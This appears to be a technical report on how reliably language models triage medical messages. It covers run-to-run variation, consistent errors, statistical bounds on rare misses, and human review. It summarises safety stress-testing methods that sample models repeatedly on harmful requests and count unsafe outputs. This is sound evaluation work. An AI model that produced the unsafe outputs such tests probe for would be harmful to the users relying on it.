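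At temperature 0, the model no longer chooses tokens at random, but the same message can still get different answers because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and their order can vary between runs.

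A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service, and the software may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size. A patient's message can therefore get slightly different scores at a busy hour than at a quiet one. The unpredictable finishing times of thousands of parallel calculations are an incomplete explanation for the changing order, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). It cites work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that the individual calculations are often perfectly repeatable when the input has a fixed shape.

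Hardware can also affect how much results vary between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two types of graphics processor, the chips that usually run these models, and found that the top token's probability varied slightly more on one type than on the other under the same settings. It varied less with larger batches. Results can also differ between companies that host the same open model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) attributes such differences partly to the hosts' prompt templates and to quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory.

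Rounding differences are tiny, so they change a token only when the two best candidates are nearly tied. For example, if D scores 5.20001 and C scores 5.20000, a rounding difference can reverse their order. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that across thousands of requests to OpenAI's models with fixed random seeds, the outputs diverged rarely and at only a few token positions. In a triage system that outputs only a letter, rounding should therefore mostly move cases already close to the boundary between two levels. If the system also writes an explanation, rounding has more chances to change the result, because reversing a near tie between two early words can lead to a different conclusion.

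How often repeated runs produce different decisions depends heavily on the model. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* tested a GPT model and a Gemini model on screening students for depression. Each model processed the same 400 cases five times at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 0.1. The GPT model's answers varied between runs on 15.5% of cases at temperature 0 and 16.5% at 0.1, compared with 1.0% and 0.8% for the Gemini model. The study tested questionnaire screening rather than triage, but it shows that a temperature of 0 does not guarantee repeatable decisions.

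Engineers can remove most of this variation with specially written software. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), such systems have produced bit-for-bit identical outputs across repeated runs and changing batches, though with some drawbacks. This makes incidents easier to investigate because someone can reproduce the answer the patient received, but that answer may still be wrong. For each message, *pᵢ* becomes either 0 or 1, so a sporadic error either disappears or occurs on every run.

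### Changes in wording

All of this concerns repeated runs on exactly the same text. Two patients with the same illness will write different messages, and a model may consistently miss the illness in one and catch it in the other. The errors would look random to the clinic, even though each would recur on every run of the same message.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They used GPT-4o to rewrite clinical cases in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more colorful, and making the tone more uncertain. Five models and a group of physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

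To guard against rewrites that changed the medical facts, the researchers also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points after rewriting, while the models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 points (MedGemma 27B) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1 32B), with GPT-4o falling by 3.6 points. Random draws are unlikely to explain this, because they would affect the original and rewritten cases alike.

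These figures combine errors in both directions, and the models tended to recommend too much care, so the figures are not rates of under-triage. The models are also old by now. But the result shows a limitation of the usual remedies, temperature 0 and voting. Both work on one version of the message, so neither addresses how the recommendation might change if the patient described the same symptoms more anxiously.

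### Temperature zero in a Japanese audit

In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) tested whether lowering the model's temperature makes triage safer. Harada combined Japanese symptom descriptions with invented patients who differed in age, health literacy, anxiety and other traits. The model had to choose one of ten actions, from waiting and resting to calling an ambulance. Six of the scenarios contained red flags, symptoms that warn of an emergency, and Harada paired them with patients to make 24 cases. For nearly all of these, the minimum acceptable action was going to an emergency department.

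The model ran on each red-flag case 15 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0, under each of two prompts. Agreement is the share of a case's runs that gave the most common action for that case.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between runs, narrative prompt | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Agreement between runs, structured prompt | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Below the minimum action, narrative prompt | 100.0% | 100.0% |
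| Below the minimum action, structured prompt | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The 99.7% figure means that only one of about 360 answers was adequate. According to Harada, temperature control made the model "more stably wrong". At temperature 0, it most often advised self-care for a sudden severe headache, for a swollen face with throat discomfort, and for bleeding that would not stop.

At temperature 1, the model often changed its answer, but nearly always from one inadequate action to another, so it missed in almost every run (*pᵢ* close to 1). A low agreement score is therefore not evidence that an error would go away in another run.

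The near-100% rate is very weak evidence about triage systems in general. The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. More importantly, both prompts told it to behave as a layperson rather than a clinician and to avoid diagnosis and treatment advice. A layperson with a sudden headache may well lie down and take a painkiller, so some of these answers may be reasonable predictions of what people do. Harada also set the minimum actions from the literature without having clinicians rate the cases. The audit is good evidence that a model's answers can be repeatable but unsafe, though it is a poor guide to how often a properly instructed model misses red flags.

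### Ten runs with and without a guideline

*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of how errors divide into random and consistent ones. Its system, also called ALLMTS, uses the guidelines nurses follow in telephone triage. The language model chooses one of 314 guidelines and answers its yes-or-no questions, which are ordered from most to least urgent. A fixed rule, rather than the model, then assigns the urgency level attached to the first question answered yes.

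The researchers compared this method with three simpler ones, all using GPT-5.2. Each method rated the same 50 scenarios ten times on a scale of five urgency levels. In the first simpler method, the model got only definitions of the levels. In the second, it could also search the web. In the third, it read the selected guideline and chose a level without working through the questions.

| Method | Right in all ten runs | Right in some runs | Wrong in all ten runs | Average accuracy |
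|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 47 | 3 | 0 | 96.6% |
| Model reads the guideline | 43 | 6 | 1 | 91.8% |
| Model with web search | 28 | 13 | 9 | 70.6% |
| Model alone | 28 | 10 | 12 | 65.8% |

With an accuracy of 65.8%, the model alone got about 17 scenarios wrong in a typical run. It got twelve scenarios wrong in every run, so roughly 70% of its errors were consistent. With web search, the share was about 61%. Voting across these runs could not have corrected the consistent errors.

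ALLMTS got no scenario wrong in every run. All its errors came from three scenarios, which it got wrong in more than half the runs on average. The errors were sporadic, but a majority vote would not necessarily have corrected them, for the same reason as in the asthma case. The fixed rule did not remove all the variation because the model's answers to the guideline questions could still change between runs.

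The split between consistent and sporadic errors includes both over-triage and under-triage, and most of the simpler methods' errors were over-triage. In a single-run comparison on the same scenarios and levels, the model alone over-triaged 30% of cases and under-triaged 4% (two scenarios). Janiszewski and colleagues do not report whether those two errors recurred. The experiment therefore shows that a model's errors can be mostly consistent, but it does not establish whether its under-triage errors are consistent.

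The gain from the guideline is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the guideline publisher's staff wrote the scenarios and each one tests a particular guideline question. On two outside sets of vignettes, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%, and under-triage was 34% and 29%. These under-triage rates include cases where ALLMTS gave no triage level. Clinicians considered many of the vignettes too short to triage without asking a question, but patients also send short messages. ALLMTS assumes that any symptom not mentioned is absent, so if a patient leaves out the decisive detail, it is likely to make the same error in every run.

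### Taking more samples

Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used many more than three or ten calls per text in some conditions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature 0.7, label texts as safe, unsafe or in need of escalation. Their simplest condition made one call per text. Others passed the text through up to three prompts with different roles and took a majority of one, three or five answers from each. The conditions with the most calls kept sampling until one label was clearly ahead, and escalated the text if no label won. These averaged about 80 to 90 calls per text.

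One dataset contained 161 chatbot responses related to suicide and self-harm. The false-negative rate, meaning the share of unsafe texts labeled safe, was 28.3% with a single call and between 28.1% and 29.8% in every other condition that produced labels. The other dataset included 50 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Every condition that produced labels missed five of these posts (10%), and Karnam and Joshi report that they were the same five each time.

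False alarms on the first dataset fell from 15.9% to 9.5% with more sampling, but this is a difference of about three texts, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

The mathematics of the method explains why the misses stayed. If the model's favorite label leads the next one by a probability gap Δ, then

*n* ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / Δ²

samples are enough to identify the favorite with probability at least 1 − δ. A gap of 0.5 requires 30 samples for 95% confidence. The guarantee is about the label the model would choose most often, and nothing in the formula refers to the correct one. If the model's favorite label for a suicidal post is "safe", further sampling will only establish that more firmly.

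Some of these misses may not be clinical errors. The second dataset labeled every post from the suicide forum unsafe. Two of the five missed posts explicitly denied suicidal intent, and one came from somebody asking how to help another person. In the first dataset, some appropriate refusals by a chatbot were labeled unsafe. Karnam and Joshi conclude that poor labels, more than the sampling method, limit the false-negative rate. That may well be right, and it means the study cannot show how often the model misses people at risk. It does show that the model's disagreements with the labels were consistent and that voting did not remove them.

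*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely clinical reason for consistent errors. The researchers gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, growing portions of conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The models settled on an ESI level after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint. Later turns hardly improved their accuracy, and deleting those turns made almost no difference. In the four models where the researchers could measure it, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, by a factor of roughly two to six in a typical case.

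Taking a majority vote over five samples did not raise this plateau for any model. Neither did a vote across the six models, which agreed with one another more than with the correct levels. If different models give too much weight to the same first complaint, they will tend to miss the same patients, and a second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The six models' predictions clustered at ESI levels 2 and 3, which implies missed emergencies among level 1 patients and over-triage of the least urgent patients. Three clinicians did far better on 50 of the same conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference level and 0 is chance agreement, each clinician scored at least 0.887, and the best model scored 0.295.

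Running a model several times on the same case is more useful for detecting unreliable answers than for choosing an answer by majority vote. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* ran a model several times on each case and accepted its answer only if the runs were very similar. Increasing the number of runs from three to ten reduced the errors among accepted cases from seven to one, but also reduced the share of cases accepted from 51.7% to 46.3%. With ten runs, more than half the cases therefore had to be handled another way. The method also cannot flag an error that the model repeats in every run, and it depends on variation between runs, most of which is lost at temperature 0.

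### Sampling as a cause of severe misses

Sampling can in principle cause a severe miss. In the first section's invented figures for the diabetic patient, the model had a 1% chance of answering B or A on a message it would usually get right. But sampling does not seem to explain most of the severe misses that researchers have measured.

ChatGPT Health's asthma misses are unlikely to be random, because they appeared in seven of eight attempts. Its five misses among 16 ketoacidosis prompts with measurements could have come from either random sampling or the varied wording. In the psychiatric test, repeated answers were stable, which suggests that the 23 misses were mostly consistent errors. None of the misses in these three groups was severe.

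The respiratory test by Xiao and colleagues is the most relevant to severe misses because it ran every question twice and found some. In the first round, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of the 50 high-risk questions, one of them severely. Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged eight, three of them severely, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged eleven, five of them severely. The test's definition of a severe error also includes any recommendation of delayed or routine care for an emergency.

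Xiao and colleagues' results do not show which misses recurred, but they allow a rough estimate for a broader outcome. The study judged whether each answer was clinically acceptable overall, which covered accuracy and warning signs as well as triage. The published rates and agreement scores imply that about 73% to 85% of the questions that received an unacceptable answer in the first round received another in the second. If every question had carried the same risk of failure, as in System B, only 13% to 28% would have done so, which suggests that bad answers in this test were largely consistent.

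Over all 150 questions, the three models made two, five and eight severe under-triage errors in the first round. The number of questions on which a model's answers in the two rounds differed by at least two levels, or switched between emergency and home or routine care, was also two, five and eight. The published totals don't show whether these were the same questions. If they were, every severe error was unstable, whereas if the two sets didn't overlap, none of the severe errors changed by that much. An unstable answer could also reflect a change that the company made to the model between rounds, rather than random error.

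Other repeated tests collected the data needed to tell random errors from consistent ones but reported them in a way that obscures the difference. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, Roberts (2026) had 23 models triage 20 referrals three times each. The scoring separated referrals that a model triaged correctly in all three runs from those it got right in only two, but it made no such distinction for under-triage. A referral with two correct runs and one dangerously low one also counted as correct, so the headline accuracy leaves out the sporadic errors that a patient whose referral is triaged only once could face.

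Sampling has been shown to cause variation between runs and could plausibly cause severe misses, but no one has yet shown that it causes a substantial share of them. Most of the errors that researchers have traced across repeated runs are ones the model makes more than half the time. This is partly because such small tests rarely detect rare errors. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of severely missing a given emergency on each run, ten runs will reveal the error only about 1% of the time.

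## Estimating the rate of an error that is rarely seen

Suppose a clinic tests a model on 100 emergencies and the model misses none. The true miss rate could be zero, but a model that misses 2% of emergencies would also miss none in such a test about 13% of the time. A clean result only puts an upper limit on the miss rate, and that limit is lower when the test includes more emergencies.

### The rule of three

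If a model misses each emergency with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of no misses in *n* emergencies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of n emergencies contains no misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With any higher miss rate, more than 95% of such tests would contain at least one miss. For 100 emergencies the bound is 3%, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score on the 100 synthetic fever emergencies is compatible with a miss rate as high as 3%.

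Showing that a miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. If 2% of contacts are emergencies, as in the invented service, that means 150,000 contacts. Someone also has to determine the correct urgency level for all 150,000, not just those the model marked as urgent. Starting from 3,000 known emergencies in hospital records takes much less work, but those patients may not describe their symptoms the way people writing to a clinic do.

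Requiring zero misses can also fail good models. A model with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the target, would miss at least one of 3,000 emergencies about 26% of the time. A larger test can allow for a few misses. The standard calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, finds the miss rate at which the probability of *x* or fewer misses is 5%, where *x* is the number observed. When *x* = 0, it is the exact form of the rule of three.

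| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 97% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 99% |

The tester has to choose the row in advance. Adding cases after each miss until the result passes would invalidate the bound.

Published intervals are usually two-sided, with 2.5% at each end, so the 3 in the rule becomes about 3.7. Seven of the fifteen psychiatric chatbots each caught all 28 of their emergencies, but the exact intervals that Weilnhammer and colleagues calculated for their miss rates extend to 12.3%, so a chatbot with a perfect score could still miss one emergency in nine.

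### Why repeated runs are not new patients

A tester who has only 30 emergencies might run each one 100 times, see no misses, and apply the rule of three to all 3,000 runs, which would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate. But if the model gives the same result each time it sees the same emergency, the other 99 runs only repeat the first. The test then contains 30 observations, and the bound is about 10%.

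Most real cases lie between these extremes. If each of the cases has *m* runs, the variance of the estimated miss rate is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*ρ* is the correlation between two runs on the same case. It is 1 for System A from the previous section, which misses the same emergencies every time, and 0 for System B, which has the same small chance of missing any emergency. With 100 runs per case and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so 3,000 runs give about as much information as 59 independent ones. A test without any misses gives no information about *ρ*, so it is cautious to use the number of cases, not runs, as the sample size.

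The same problem arises when several models answer the same vignettes. The psychiatric test had 23 misses in 415 emergency trials. Treating those trials as independent gives an exact 95% interval of 3.5% to 8.2%. The published interval, which accounts for the reuse of 28 vignettes and 15 chatbots, is 1.8% to 15.9%, three times as wide. Its width implies that the 415 trials contain about as much information as 65 independent ones.

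The 23 misses were clustered in just nine vignettes. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B made 14 of them. Two vignettes accounted for 12 misses: seven chatbots missed a person with panic disorder who had stopped functioning and could not stay safe alone, and five missed a person with advanced dementia and severe delirium. Another set of 28 vignettes could easily have contained no cases like these two, or several more, and the narrower interval does not account for that possibility.

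### Running one prompt a hundred times

Repeated runs do answer a narrower question, which is how often a model fails on one particular message. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, adapted a method that engineers use on electronics, where heat or vibration brings out faults sooner. The method, APST for short, has four steps:

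1. Choose prompts from every risk category. Broadwater took about 90 from a benchmark of harmful requests, five for each of 18 categories.
2. Fix the model, prompt and temperature, and run the prompt many times. The main comparison used 100 runs at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.
3. Have a judge model label every response as safe or as one of several kinds of failure.
4. Divide failures by runs to get a failure rate for each prompt, then average over the prompts. Multiplying the average by the expected number of queries gives an expected number of failures in use.

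All four models failed on some runs, even at temperature 0. How much their failure rates differed depended on the definition of failure, much as miss rates in triage depend on the definition of a miss. When only harmful responses counted as failures, Gemma 3N E4B failed 4.25 times as often as GPT-OSS 20B. Adding responses that should have been refusals raised the ratio to 11.4, and adding gibberish lowered it to 2.5, because GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of runs.

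Broadwater also compared these results with a conventional test of three runs per prompt. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures after 100 runs than after three. That is bound to happen if any failures are sporadic. A prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 97% chance of getting through three runs without a failure, but only a 37% chance of getting through 100. The short test does not necessarily underestimate the average failure rate, because even a single run per prompt estimates that average without bias. But a single run cannot identify which prompts carry a small risk.

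For triage, a tester could apply the same steps to a message from a patient with asthma and count every level below the minimum as a failure. Rare errors would require many more runs. Broadwater found that estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt, but those models failed often. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, 50 runs will usually contain no failures, and the estimate will look stable at zero.

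The calculation treats runs as independent. Broadwater describes this as an approximation, since runs on the same server may share conditions that affect them all.

### Counting responses until the first failure

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many responses to a prompt it takes to get the first unsafe one. If every response has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe response takes 1,000 attempts on average but has a 10% chance of coming within the first 105. A cautious forecast for this prompt would therefore be about 105 responses.

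The difficulty is that most prompts will not produce an unsafe response before the money runs out. Medical trials have the same problem with patients who are still alive when the trial ends, and the method borrows its statistics from them:

1. Run a set of training prompts many times each (500 in the experiments) and train a model to predict, from the text of a prompt, how soon an unsafe response is likely.
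2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts and decide, before running any of them, how many responses each may use. Prompts with long predicted times use more of the budget, so the procedure includes them less often and gives those it does include more weight.
3. Run each selected prompt until it produces an unsafe response or reaches its limit.
4. Estimate how often the first unsafe response arrived earlier than predicted, and make the predictions more cautious until this happens for no more than, say, 10% of prompts.
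5. For a new prompt, report the adjusted prediction as a lower bound. This requires no further sampling from the language model.

The guarantee holds even if repeated responses to a prompt depend on one another. Davidov and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, using about 30 million completions of sentences from a toxicity dataset. Their bounds held for close to the intended 90% of prompts at every budget they tried. An automatic classifier labeled the completions as toxic or non-toxic, so its errors affect the results.

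The method would need changes before it could support a claim about missed emergencies, because its 90% guarantee is an average over all prompts. If 2% of contacts are emergencies, the bound could be wrong for every one of them and still hold for 98% of contacts. Calibrating on emergencies alone would fix this, but the bound could still be wrong for everyone in a rarer group within them, such as patients with meningitis. Davidov and colleagues state that the guarantee does not extend to subgroups and that it can fail if the prompts people send change over time.

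### Certifying each class or escalating all of it

Averages cause similar trouble when a model makes one decision much more often than another. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, deal with this by requiring a separate bound for each kind of decision. They wanted to know when a quantized, or compressed, model could replace the full version. The task was to accept or reject pieces of information extracted from patient records. Their procedure, CERTA, works as follows:

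1. Run both versions on a set of calibration cases. Record whether they disagree, and record the margin between the compressed model's scores for "accept" and "reject".
2. Split the cases into two classes according to the compressed model's own decision, which will also be available in use.
3. In each class, try 50 minimum margins. For each one, count the cases that clear it and the disagreements among them, and calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the disagreement rate.
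4. Use the lowest minimum margin whose bound is within the limit, for example 5%. Cases below it go to the full model.
5. If no margin meets the limit, send the whole class to the full model.

Trying many margins makes it more likely that one will produce a good-looking bound by chance. The procedure compensates by dividing its overall 10% error allowance among the 100 combinations of class and margin, which leaves 0.1% for each. The rule of three then becomes roughly a rule of seven, because ln 0.001 is about −6.9. Even with no disagreements, a class needs 135 cases to meet a 5% limit.

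BioMistral-7B rejected only 4 of the calibration cases, so the lowest possible bound for its rejected class was 82.2%. OpenBioLLM-70B rejected 91, so its lowest possible bound was 7.3%. Both classes were too small to certify, and the procedure escalated every case in them. MMed-Llama-3.1-70B had enough rejections but disagreed with its full version too often, and its lowest bound was 8.4%.

A single limit for both classes would have hidden some of the disagreement between the compressed and full models. Under such a limit, OpenBioLLM-70B's compressed version passed overall but disagreed with the full model on 17.4% of the rejections it was allowed to handle.

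Lazem and Teahan distinguish these results, which use the same calibration data to choose the margins and calculate the bounds, from a stricter version that uses separate data for each. Only the stricter version has the formal guarantee. Neither version measures whether the full model is right, so if the full model and the model compared with it both reject a correct finding, the procedure counts that as agreement.

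In triage, the classes could be the urgency levels the model assigns, and a clinician's level could replace the full model's answer. If a team could not certify the model's low-urgency class, it would send every contact in that class to a human. The limit would have to be far below 5%, because only 2% of the invented service's contacts are emergencies and a model that never assigned D would pass. Even a limit of 1 in 1,000 low-urgency contacts would allow about 10 missed emergencies, or 5% of the service's total.

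### Does testing at temperature 0 hide rare failures?

APST and the method of Davidov and colleagues run each prompt many times, whereas many benchmarks run it only once, often at temperature 0. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues that single-run tests systematically underestimate the risk of rare, dangerous outputs, which appear only when testers draw many samples and vary the prompts.

The argument is sound for a system that runs at a higher temperature in use than in testing. In the simplest case, the model outputs only a level. If it has a 1% chance of missing an emergency at temperature 1, it picks the correct level every time at temperature 0, so the test doesn't detect the risk. System B would then have a measured miss rate of 0% and a true rate of 1%.

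Testing at temperature 0 can also overestimate the miss rate, because it turns a likely miss into a certain one. If the model misses each of 2 emergencies out of 100 in 60% of runs at temperature 1 and always catches the other 98, the true miss rate is 1.2%, but the test at temperature 0 gives 2%. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether most misses come from emergencies the model rarely misses or from ones it usually misses.

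The measurements are mixed too. In Broadwater's preliminary experiment, Gemma's failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main comparison, the failure rates of three models changed little between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS 20B's fell from about 8% to 3%. In Harada's audit of self-triage, nearly every answer was inadequate at both temperatures. The word "systematically" is therefore too strong for average failure rates, though the warning is fair for sporadic errors.

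A system that will run at temperature 0 should be tested at temperature 0, but one pass may not be enough, because rounding can change the answers between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between supposedly identical runs. Extra runs at a higher temperature are still useful for finding near misses, where the correct level narrowly beat a lower one and a small change in wording might lead the model to choose the lower one.

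### Dividing a fixed budget between cases and runs

A test with *N* emergencies and *k* runs on each has two sources of uncertainty, the choice of cases and the randomness of the runs. If *σ²* is the variance of the miss probability *pᵢ* between cases and *w* is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), then

variance of the estimated miss rate = *σ²*/*N* + *w*/(*Nk*)

More runs reduce only the second term, while more cases reduce both. The table applies this to a budget of 3,000 runs, showing the chance of seeing at least one miss for three kinds of error, each with an average miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

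| Cases × runs per case | Always misses 1 in 1,000 emergencies | Misses 1 in 100 emergencies in 10% of runs | Misses any emergency in 0.1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 × 3 | 63% | 93% | 95% |
| 300 × 10 | 26% | 86% | 95% |
| 30 × 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If runs are the only cost, more cases are never worse for finding a first miss. In practice a new case often costs far more than a run, because clinicians have to agree on its correct level. If a new case costs *c* and a run costs *r*, the most precise estimate for the money comes from about

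*k* = √[(*c*/*r*) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*]

runs per case. When a case costs 100 times as much as a run, this is about 3 runs if *ρ* is 0.9 and 30 if *ρ* is 0.1. The psychiatric results suggest a small number. When Weilnhammer and colleagues collected three answers to each message, all three agreed 91.1% of the time, and taking the majority raised the share of emergencies caught only from 94.3% to 94.9%.

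A team that mainly fears consistent errors should therefore use nearly all its runs on different emergencies, covering many illnesses and ways of describing them. If it also wants to know whether the misses it finds are sporadic, it can save some runs to repeat those cases. With 3,000 runs, it could test 2,500 emergencies once each, at the temperature the system will use, and keep 500 for repeats. If it found no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.12%, only slightly worse than the 0.1% from testing 3,000 emergencies.

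The team uses the other 500 runs to rerun every missed emergency 20 times. If the miss recurs in all 20 runs, its probability is at least 86% with 95% confidence, so voting is unlikely to help and the team should look for a rule that covers such cases. If it never recurs, its probability is below 14%, and taking the most urgent of several answers would probably catch it. The team must exclude these reruns from the overall miss rate, because it chose the cases for having failed.

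Any runs left over can go to emergencies that the model got right but where a delay would be especially dangerous. Twenty clean runs on one of these messages would again show only that the risk of an error is below 14%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs on that one message, which is the entire budget.

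## Why severe errors pass human review

Testing before launch cannot rule out rare errors, so a service also relies on its staff to notice the ones that remain. But staff use the urgency levels the model assigns to decide which cases to read first, and a severe error puts an urgent case among those they read last.

In the invented service, a nurse opens each of the 190 contacts with level D within minutes. If one of them were a mild cold, she would notice the mistake immediately. The ten missed emergencies are among the 9,810 contacts with lower levels, which may wait for hours or days. All 190 cases she has opened were emergencies, so the model appears to make no mistakes. Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when people check mainly the cases with one kind of result.

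### Auditing the low-urgency cases

An obvious remedy is for an auditor to read a random sample of the low-urgency cases. The table shows what the auditor would find in samples of different sizes from the invented service, assuming they recognize every missed emergency.

| Share audited | Cases read | Misses found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 490 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10% | 981 | 1 | 35% |
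| 26% | 2,551 | 2.6 | 5% |
| 50% | 4,905 | 5 | 0.1% |

If 10 emergencies are wrongly rated low-urgency, an audit of a random 5% of low-urgency cases will find 0.5 of them on average, and most such audits will find none. Finding none is only weak reassurance, because even with 58 missed emergencies, about one audit in 20 would find none.

Auditors can find more misses by sampling where misses are more likely. In most of the tests described earlier, models rated missed emergencies only one level too low. Suppose that the model assigned level C to 1,000 of the 9,810 cases and that all ten misses are among them. Reading 490 of those 1,000 would find about five. But this sample contains no A or B cases, so auditors would never find an emergency that the model placed two or three levels too low.

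An audit at the end of the month can help estimate the miss rate, but it finds missed cases too late to help those patients.

Clinics also cannot reliably learn of their misses from what happens to patients afterwards, because a patient who gets worse may go to a different hospital, and nobody may connect the visit with the earlier message. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. One of the studies it covers reported that 53% of patients triaged as emergencies had no emergency department visit within 48 hours, but did not report under-triage. Among the studies that reported it, the under-triage rate ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and the review suggests that the lowest figure may reflect a definition limited to harmful errors. The absence of reported harm is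 mildly encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence of safety than a check of the patients whom the tools sent home.

### Confirming only the urgent decisions

Some proposed safeguards focus human attention on the cases that the model has already ranked as urgent. Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026), in *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, simulated a crowded outpatient department in an Indian district hospital. They also had Claude Sonnet rate the urgency of 368 synthetic patients as Critical, High, Medium or Low. It rated 12 of the 13 Critical patients correctly and the other one as Medium.

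One recommendation for real use is that a senior nurse confirm every Critical and High decision before the patient enters the queue. This check would not have caught the missed patient, whom the model rated Medium, because Medium decisions need no confirmation. Most of the model's 61 under-triage errors were patients who belonged in Medium but were rated Low, so the check would not have caught those either.

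The check would still take a lot of work, because a nurse would have to confirm more than half of all decisions. The simulated system reassessed waiting patients and used their medical histories to raise some urgency levels, which left about 203 of the 368 patients in Critical or High. The only under-triage the nurse could correct would be a Critical patient labeled High.

Gupta and colleagues also recommend periodic audits and a rule that flags patients for reassessment once they have waited too long for their condition. The waiting rule is better suited to this problem because it can flag patients at any urgency level. But it works only after a delay, and setting the right threshold depends on the system having identified the patient's condition correctly. In the simulation, Medium patients waited 102 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for Critical patients.

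The missed case may not have been an emergency. The patient had white discharge, itching and burning, which usually suggest a common infection, and the labels came from a synthetic dataset. The paper also states that the model under-triaged no Critical patient in this patient's group, which contradicts its report of this case. The safeguard has a gap either way, because a check limited to cases rated as high urgency cannot find an emergency rated as low urgency.

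### Routing by the model's confidence

Another approach is to have a human read the cases where the model's confidence is low. This helps only if its confidence tends to be lower when it misses an emergency.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on triage conversations that they generated from real emergency department records. Eleven models read completed conversations from 1,013 visits and scored each of the five ESI levels. The highest score counted as the model's confidence. The researchers compared average confidence on correct answers and on severe misses, here meaning level 4 or 5 for a patient recorded as level 1 or 2.

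Most models with at least ten severe misses were about as confident on those misses as on their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident on their severe misses. The researchers gave the averages only in a plot, so it is hard to say how large the difference was.

GPT-5.6 assigned too low an urgency level in 37.3% of cases and Claude Fable 5 in 41.3%, compared with 33.7% to 62.1% for the other nine models, so neither was especially good at avoiding under-triage. Both made fewer errors of several levels than many of the open models. The case set was deliberately enriched with urgent patients, so these rates do not predict those in an ordinary emergency department.

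MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, never assigned level 4 or 5, so it had no severe misses under this definition, although it under-triaged 40.5% of patients. Its average confidence on correct answers was 0.451, so a rule that sent every answer with confidence below 0.5 to a human would probably send many correct ones.

Confidence-based routing should at least find more misses than a random audit of the same size. Suppose the invented service sends the least confident 10% of its low-urgency answers, 981 cases, to a nurse. If confidence is unrelated to error, she will find one of the ten misses on average, the same as in the random audit. If the model is more confident when it misses an emergency, she will probably find fewer. In the psychiatric test of Weilnhammer and colleagues, all 23 misses came with high confidence, so this kind of routing might have found none of them.

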